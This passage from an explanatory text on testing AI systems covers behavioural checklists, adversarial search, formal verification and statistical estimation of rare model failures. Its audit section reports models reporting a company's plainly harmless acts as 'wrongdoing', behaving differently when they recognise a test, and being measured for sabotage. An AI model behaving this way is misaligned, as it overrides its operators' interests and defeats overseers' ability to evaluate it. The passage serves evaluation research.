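- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding a complaint to a review shouldn't make its score more positive.

Templates turn each idea into hundreds of sentences. In a study with practitioners, those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. The models they tested are long out of date, but the grid also works for newer ones because it describes behaviour and doesn't depend on how a model is built.

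Invariance tests are an example of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the right answer for a new input. In the letter-sorting office, a tester could change the sender's name in 1,000 letters and compare the classifier's answers before and after. Suppose 120 letters go to a different department. Both versions of a letter belong in the same department, so at least one answer in each of those 120 pairs is wrong. The classifier has therefore made at least 120 errors in 2,000 answers, or 6%. The tester can work this out without knowing the correct department for any letter.

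The test gives only a minimum number of errors, because the classifier may be wrong both times about a letter whose department didn't change. A classifier that sends every letter to accounts would pass every invariance test, so testers also need some cases with known answers. They also have to be right about which changes are irrelevant. If the office has separate teams for different regions, for example, changing the sender's town could properly change the department. Wiesbrock notes that metamorphic testing produces more test cases but doesn't make them representative of real use.

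### Searches that learn where failures lie

A fixed set of tests covers only what its writers thought of. A search algorithm can go further by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, but if a system fails very rarely, almost every test returns the same result and the algorithm has little to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, dealt with this problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Adversarial testing was already well established, as they acknowledge, but it typically required expert knowledge or a score showing how close each test had come to failure, while their method needed only a record of whether the agent failed each test.

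They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other controlled a humanoid body, and any fall, detected from the height of its head, counted as a failure. The search could choose only the starting conditions of an episode, which were the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the humanoid. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

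Uesato and colleagues got enough failures to learn from by using records of the same agent from earlier in training, when it was weaker and failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

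| Agent | Episodes needed with random starts | Episodes needed with the predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The episode counts are medians of the expected number for five agents. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method, rerunning the starts that had caused falls during training, typically found a humanoid failure in about 10,000 episodes. However, one of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of those starts, although it could still fall from others.

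The starting conditions all came from the distribution the agent would normally face, so every failure the search found could also occur in ordinary use of the simulator. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker versions. If training removes the old failure modes and introduces a new one, the predictor may steer the search away from it.

Uesato and colleagues also show that, with a perfect predictor of failure, the quickest way to find a failure is to run the single riskiest starting condition repeatedly. A search designed only for speed may therefore reveal just one failure mode. They instead drew a fresh batch of starting conditions each time, which makes the failures found more varied.

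In aviation, engineers had already developed a search with a different target. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to examine software that keeps aircraft from colliding. The algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. At each moment of a simulated flight it chooses a disturbance, such as an unexpected manoeuvre by a pilot, and it receives a score at the end:

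score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a failure, or − closest distance if there was none

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so two independent disturbances with a 10% chance each (1% together) score better than one with a 0.1% chance, if both scenarios lead to a near-collision. The distance term shows whether the search is getting closer to a near-collision, which a yes-or-no result cannot do.

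A later version of adaptive stress testing compares two systems by searching for events in which one fails and the other doesn't. This can identify situations where a new system does worse than the one it replaces, even if the new system is safer overall.

In 2018, Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found likelier collisions than a tree search did, with fewer runs of the simulator. But *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reported that such searches tended to find crashes that the car couldn't have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. If any collision counts as a failure, so does a pedestrian running into the side of a stationary car. The researchers added knowledge about driving to the score, and the search then found a wider range of failures.

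### Automated audits of language models

A simulator can detect a collision, but a conversation with a language model has no equivalent event to detect. Since 2025, laboratories have released tools that use other language models to run and score the tests. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts with a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any software the tested model can operate. A judge model then scores the conversation for many kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception.

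Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 descriptions on 14 models. The models sometimes tried to report a company's "wrongdoing" even when it was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This result is useful because it suggests a failure mode that others can test for, in which a model reacts to a story that resembles a scandal without considering whether anyone is harmed. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 more descriptions and a check on how realistic the conversations are, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

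Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, concentrates on one behaviour, whereas Petri explores many at once. The tester describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them, and has a judge model score each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and a model's bias in favour of itself. It also compared judge models' scores with people's scores for 40 conversations, and the best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

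That level of agreement is enough to compare models, but individual conversations can still be misjudged. A developer should therefore have someone read a conversation before publishing it as an example of failure. The share of hits can show that one model is more prone to the behaviour than another in scenarios written to produce it, but not how often users will encounter it.

### What a found failure proves

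A hit proves that a failure exists but not how often it occurs, and the share of hits in a search can be far from the failure rate. With the predictor, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 33 episodes, compared with once in 110,000 from random starts. Anyone who took the first figure for the agent's failure rate would overstate it more than 3,000 times. (Testers can correct for this if they know how the search chose its inputs, as the next section explains.)

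Researchers face a related problem when they collect the failures they find into a benchmark. To build an adversarial test set, they typically ask people to write questions for a particular model and keep those it gets wrong. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that absolute scores on such a set can't be used to judge a model's ability. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can gather enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. A similar enough model will also score badly, however capable both are.

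The same procedure would give even a careful, well-qualified person a score of 0%. Some questions have no agreed answer, so that person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and the test would include only those disagreements. Researchers can avoid a guaranteed zero by using weaker models to select the questions, but Bowman notes that this can still distort the scores by any amount.

One reply is that a test can rank models correctly even if it is useless for measuring their ability. Bowman treats this as a largely separate issue and leaves it open. Whether the ranking is correct depends on how the compared models relate to the model used to select the questions. Suppose models A and B are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A scores 0% and B scores 90% on a test built from A's mistakes, and the scores are reversed on a test built from B's, so either test would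 show a large difference between two equally good models. But if C is right 95% of the time and D 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated to A's, the test built from A's mistakes will rank C and D correctly.

Real models often share mistakes, so filtering a test set may change how models rank. Phang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) by filtering test sets with 18 different models. The rankings could be unstable and depended heavily on the model used for filtering. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

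A developer can therefore use an adversarially built set to look for weaknesses and, with some caution, to compare models that were not used to build it. Bowman recommends that anyone describing a model's failure make clear whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. Reporting the model's score on ordinary questions of the same kind would also help. If a model fails 80% of adversarially chosen arithmetic questions and 1% of ordinary ones, a reader who sees only the first number will underestimate its arithmetic ability.

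### Proving that a failure cannot occur

Even a long search that finds nothing can't rule out a failure. Formal verification can, but only for a set of inputs and a property that someone has defined mathematically. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, explain that a verifier starts with a trained network *N*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a condition *Q* on its outputs. *Q* usually describes the failure. The verifier determines whether there is an input *x* for which

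*P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) are both true.

If any input satisfies *P* and causes the failure, the verifier returns one as a counterexample. Otherwise, the failure cannot occur for inputs that satisfy *P*. In one example, the claim is that a tiny network's output stays below 25 for all non-negative inputs. The input (2, 1) gives 14, which is consistent with the claim, but a verifier would find a counterexample such as (1, 3), which gives 26.

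An invented example shows how a proof can succeed. A small network sets the power of a heater, in kilowatts, from two sensor readings *x* and *y* that lie between 0 and 1:

power = max(0, 2*x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

The engineers want to prove that the power never exceeds 2.5. The first term is at most 2, when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The second is at most 1, when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The power is therefore at most 3, which isn't good enough. But this bound is too cautious, because *x* can't be 0 and 1 at the same time. Splitting the inputs into two halves gives a better one:

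| Readings | First term, at most | Second term, at most | Power, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *x* from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The limit of 2.5 holds in both halves, so it holds for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings. Many verifiers work roughly this way, calculating bounds and splitting the problem further where the bounds are too loose. Large networks are hard to verify because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

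The certificate covers only readings between 0 and 1. If a faulty sensor returns *x* = 1.3 while *y* is 0, the power is 2.6. The certificate also covers only the stated property. A network that always sets the power to 0 would pass too, although it would never heat the room. The proof is about the formula, so it applies to the installed program only if that program calculates the formula correctly.

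The choice of property matters just as much for image classifiers. Amir and colleagues note that most research has tried to prove that small changes to a particular input can't change the network's answer. For a photograph, such a proof might cover every combination of slightly lighter or darker pixels. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, or that the classifier works in fog, with a new camera or on other photographs.

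For many tasks, nobody can write down the correct answer to every input, so Amir and colleagues verified agreement between networks instead. They trained several networks independently on the same task and used a verifier to find how far each pair could disagree over a whole range of inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. They then repeatedly removed the quarter of the networks that disagreed most with the others. In tests that included balancing a pole, controlling internet traffic and doing arithmetic, this was effective at selecting the networks that coped best with unfamiliar inputs. The proofs establish how closely the networks agree, but the method also relies on the hypothesis that agreement is a sign of correctness, and networks trained on the same data could share a mistake.

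Verified networks have grown considerably since 2017, when a verifier called Reluplex proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The benchmarks in the annual neural network verification competition have since included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove, because a property is much easier to prove for very small changes to one image than for large ones. No comparable guarantee exists for the open-ended answers of a leading language model, partly because these models are so large and partly because properties such as "gives honest advice" have no agreed mathematical definition that a verifier could check.

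A verifier can also run out of time without an answer. Suppose a developer checks 100 photographs that a classifier labels correctly. The verifier proves that small changes can't alter the label for 60 of them, finds counterexamples for 25 and runs out of time on the other 15. The share of these photographs with a stable label is between 60% and 75%. The developer should report all three counts, along with the size of the changes allowed.

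## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand prompts, but a service that answers billions of messages a day will produce it thousands of times a day. Before release, developers have no incident reports to count, and deliberately searching for failures doesn't show how often they occur. They therefore have to estimate the rate from tests that may not contain any failures.

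### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, so the result is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

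The true rate may be far below this limit, or zero. The limit is valid only if the trials resemble real use and the tester notices every failure. If a judge model detects only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts with 100 answers each. They provide much more information about those 30 prompts than about any others. If some prompts reliably cause failures and the rest never do, the relevant *n* is 30, and the upper limit is about 10%.

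### Randomness in the queries and in the answers

Chance affects both which query a user sends and, when a language model samples its answers, which answer it gives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by defining a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour.

Suppose model A has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it answers a query, whatever the query is, while model B always fails on one query in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. A test that runs each query once will find about the same failure rate for both. But someone who sends model A the same query 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure, while repeating a query doesn't change whether model B fails. B's developer may be able to block the few queries that cause failures, but A's developer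 has to change the model.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. If 9,990 of 10,000 queries have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other ten have one of 2%, the aggregate risk is 26%. Without those ten it would be 9.5%, so a thousandth of the queries accounts for most of the risk. However, blocking them would not be enough for a larger service, because a million queries with the lower probability would produce ten failures on average.

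A test that takes one answer per query can miss nearly all rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, first taking only the most probable answer and then sampling 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but at least one of its sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

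Some of this increase may come from errors by the judge model that labelled the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even when the tested model never fails. The actual judge flagged answers to far fewer of the requests given to Olmo, which suggests that its mistakes are usually rarer, though it could make more of them on other models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The problem gets worse as failures get rarer, because false alarms may outnumber real failures.

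### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test that contains none. They use the fact that elicitation probabilities vary between queries even when every answer in the test is harmless. The method has four steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability *p*.
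2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The result is a forecast of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel pattern, gives an approximately straight line with these scores.

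If a developer tests 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) | Measured |
| Top 0.1% | 10⁻³ (0.1%) | Measured |
| Top 0.01% | 10^−2.25 (0.56%) | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 10^−1.69 (2.1%) | Forecast |

On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The developer would forecast an elicitation probability of about 2% for the worst of 100,000 queries, compared with about 0.1% for the worst query in the test.

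Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for four Claude models that are now several generations old. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to the results from all the test queries rather than focusing on the ten highest.

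| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough. Their accuracy also varied. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the new method's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers a false sense of security. The new method leans towards caution, since its forecasts were too low less often than an unbiased method's would be, which is about half the time.

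Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this probability without sampling any answers, but it excludes other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary instructions that might lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst instruction was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, but many of these probabilities were already high enough to observe in the test.

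The method depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in use. Past conversations or a small public trial could provide suitable queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of such changes. They also extrapolated to deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular service might require extrapolating by a factor of a million. With only ten scores, a different sample of queries could also change the line considerably.

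### Importance sampling

Later researchers have mostly worked on measuring very small probabilities without extrapolating. Ordinary sampling is slow. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, even 100,000 answers will contain only about ten failures, so the estimate will have a relative error of around 30%.

In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each failure then counts for less, according to how much likelier the proposal made it:

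estimate = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *k* answers from the proposal, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. The answer's weight is *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ), the probability that the original model would give it divided by the probability that the proposal gives it. Testers can use the same correction after a search that favours risky inputs, such as the earlier search for falls by a simulated humanoid, if they know how much more likely the search made each input.

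An invented model shows why the choice of proposal matters. It has two possible harmful answers, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

| | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00016 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Harmless answers | 99.99% | 50% | | 49.99% | |

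In 500 answers, the good proposal produces about 250 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would see no failures 95% of the time.

The poor proposal also fails about half the time, but it almost never gives answer B. In 95% of runs, B doesn't appear, and the estimate is about 0.8 in 10,000. In most of the other runs, B appears once, and its huge weight pushes the estimate to about 4.8 in 10,000. These errors cancel out over many runs, so the method is statistically unbiased. But a developer who does one run will usually get an estimate that is too low. If B were the more common failure in the original model, the underestimate would be much worse.

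Angell and colleagues use activation steering to build their proposal distribution. They record a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add it to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can mix the steered model with the original or steer only the first few words. They choose these settings automatically on a small part of the data.

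They could use this method to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which is too few to check the lowest estimates precisely. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will appear about once in such a sample, and one appearance is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

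The method measures the risk of one query at a time, and small changes in wording can change that risk greatly. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. The rewordings were not designed to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe when users ask the same thing differently.

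To deal with this, they combined many single-query estimates. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict how likely the riskiest of a number of other queries was to exceed a given risk, and the predictions were close to the results for the remaining 70%. This test was fairly easy because a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request in both parts. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

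### Training a copy of the model to fail

Activation steering needs examples of the failure, which may be unavailable if the failure is rare enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a copy of the model to fail more often and uses that copy as the proposal. The training needs no examples of failure, but it needs a signal that tends to rise as the model gets closer to failing.

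For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command. Many delete commands are harmless, and these only waste samples. A signal that leaves out some ways of deleting data is a much worse problem, because the copy may rarely use them, just as the poor proposal rarely gave answer B.

In each round, the program samples answers from the copy and adjusts its weights to increase

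signal − λ × (difference from the original model)

The second term discourages the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail. The program adjusts λ during training according to how uneven the importance weights are. At the end, it draws new answers from the copy and applies the importance sampling formula.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In most of them, a particular word, or part of a word, appeared in a short text. The probabilities of these events can be calculated precisely, though the events themselves are harmless. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step, so the researchers could add up the chances that the chosen word would first appear at each step, even in texts where it never appeared. The resulting reference values had relative errors of about 1% for the rarest events.

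For 50-step texts and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 answers for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. The saving in total computing was smaller, at around 950 times, because training the copy is expensive. For more common events, training can cost more than it saves, as in these tests where three words had to appear in a set order:

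| Probability of the event | Ordinary answers needed | Answers needed from the trained copy | Ordinary computing cost divided by the new method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| About 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

In the first row, the new method needs far fewer answers but about 60 times as much computing. It becomes worthwhile at a probability of roughly 1 in 30,000. The tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, and signals that the researchers knew to be informative. The tests are strong evidence that the estimation works when the signal is good, but they give much less indication of how it would work for an event such as "the agent deceives its user", where a good signal is harder to find.

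### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Splitting methods reach the failure in stages, so they do not need a proposal distribution. If there are six stages, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage passes it, the probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A tester can estimate each one-in-ten probability with a modest number of samples by copying the cases that pass a stage and continuing from the copies.

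*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to partly written answers. Suppose a program starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses after a few words. Ten look as if they might become harmful. The program then continues 500 copies from those ten and 500 from the other 990. The copies from the ten share their original total weight of 10/1,000, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If five of these copies become harmful and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

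The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the answers, because each group keeps its total weight and all the text comes from the original model. But bad grouping makes the method inefficient. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Grouping by how toxic the text was so far was only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, probably because the first words of a toxic story often look harmless. When the program grouped answers by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity later, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

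Liu and colleagues also report that their best versions were more accurate than the method of Angell and colleagues, with errors of 1% to 4% compared with 35%. These figures are much less precise than they look, because the reference value has a relative error of about 28%. It came from about a million ordinary answers, which at this probability contain only 13 toxic stories. The spread between runs is better evidence, and by that measure Angell and colleagues' method was about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in this test, though a team more familiar with it might have set it up better. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the results for three kinds of harmful request covered probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, where ordinary sampling is already practical.

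A clearer advantage is that the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, which raised the true probability of failure from about 4 in 100,000 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference value. The two importance sampling methods gave estimates that were around 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

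*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting for a different kind of rare event. It estimates how often a random input leads to a particular word when the model always gives its most probable next word, so that only the input varies. The method repeatedly keeps the internal activations closest to producing the chosen word and varies them slightly, which is easier to do gradually with activations than with text. However, some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text, and the results depend on a statistical approximation of what normal activations look like.

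### Estimates from prompts and responses alone

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for outside auditors, who usually can't see a model's weights or activations. RareTrap draws random numbers and uses another language model's vocabulary to turn them into a prompt. It sends the prompt to the tested model and scores the response for severity, for example by its length. It then keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, varies the random numbers behind them, and repeats the process.

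If the program keeps the top 10% in each of two rounds, and 30 of the next 100 responses reach the chosen severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long responses in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for repetitive ones in the ten with public weights. They report that as few as 200 responses were enough for an estimate.

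These probabilities apply to prompts assembled from random numbers, which may not resemble what users write. The probabilities changed substantially when a different language model supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe them as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs a severity score with intermediate values. Length provides one, but with a yes-or-no judgement the program cannot tell which prompts are closer to producing the behaviour.

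The methods differ in what they allow to vary as well as in the access they need:

| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Queries and answers | Probabilities of given answers, or many sampled answers |
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to one query | Model weights |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to one query | Model weights, with the ability to train a copy |
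| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Answers to one query | Internal activations, and the ability to continue partial answers |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Internal activations and final layer |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Inputs | Prompts and responses only |

A probability from one kind of method can't replace a probability from the other. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a harmful answer to one query, users may still get harmful answers regularly by asking something else. A study that considers only the model's most probable answer misses failures that appear only when the model samples. To estimate the risk in use, a developer needs the elicitation probabilities of many realistic queries and a way to extrapolate from them to untested queries.

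### Checking an estimate of a rare probability

Estimates of tiny probabilities are hard to check because the true values are also hard to find. Parulekar and Liu used reference values from an earlier project that had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in a sample of that size, so the reference values for the rarest events have a relative error of 48%.

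Deciding how to score the errors is also difficult. Ordinary squared error gives almost no weight to the rarest events. If the true probability is one in a billion and a method returns zero, the squared error is 10⁻¹⁸. A 10% error on a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives a squared error of 10⁻¹², a million times larger. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities solves this, but the error is then infinite whenever a method returns zero, as some methods often do.

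Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and lets the user choose which mistakes count more. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the basic penalty is

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when *p* is zero. A further weight makes an error by a given factor count about equally for rare and very rare events. The number α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high receive about the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large. For any α, the score is proper, meaning that it rewards honest estimates, as the Brier score does.

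The choice of α changed which method scored best. With roughly equal penalties, the new splitting method beat the strongest existing one on models with one and four layers and tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the existing method won because it tends to overestimate. A proper score removes the incentive to exaggerate deliberately, but the least biased of several imperfect methods may still lose. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while a developer with a limited budget for investigating failures may not. All these tests used very small models and random inputs, so the rankings may not apply to a modern chatbot.

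Developers can use the score to compare methods on events with known probabilities, but not to check whether an estimate for a new failure is right. One common diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how evenly the importance weights are spread. A low value indicates that a few answers dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that a high value is less informative, because the weights don't reflect failures that never appeared in the sample. In the example with the poor proposal, A is the only harmful answer sampled in 95% of runs. All the failures in those runs have the same weight, so their effective sample size looks perfect even though the estimate is too low.

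Repeating the estimate with a differently built proposal is more likely to expose missed failures. A developer can also compare the estimate with ordinary sampling. If the estimate is one in a million but two failures turn up in 10,000 ordinary answers, something is wrong, because that would happen by chance in only about one in 20,000 such samples. A sample of 10,000 with no failures would be compatible with the estimate, but also with a rate 300 times higher.

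Some published estimates are far too small for any such check. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues list a probability of about 5 in a trillion, which would be safer to report only as "very low". They checked their method against 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which can't confirm a rate much below 1 in 10,000. When Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories, the probability involved was about 1 in 80,000. Yang and colleagues have checked estimates down to about one in a billion, but only for how often particular words appear in text from small models.

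## Failures observed in deployed systems

Estimates of a system's failures made before release depend on test inputs resembling real use, which people can check once the system is deployed. A hospital may treat different patients from those in the developer's data, or its staff may respond to alerts in ways the developer didn't expect. Some failures appear only when a system works on a task for hours, while its tests lasted minutes. But records of use miss failures that go unnoticed or unreported.

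### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

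Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, which gives these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
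| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians had given most of the flagged patients with sepsis timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients the model flagged.

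University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic reported higher accuracy than researchers found. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, points out that a model developed this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could correctly flag a patient whose doctor already suspected an infection. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition, but Epic's standard for success did not require alerts to give doctors new information.

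Other hospitals had similar trouble with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Whether an alert is better than no alert

A hospital can always switch the alerts off. To decide whether it should, it has to weigh the cases they catch against the false alarms. Net benefit combines the two in one number:

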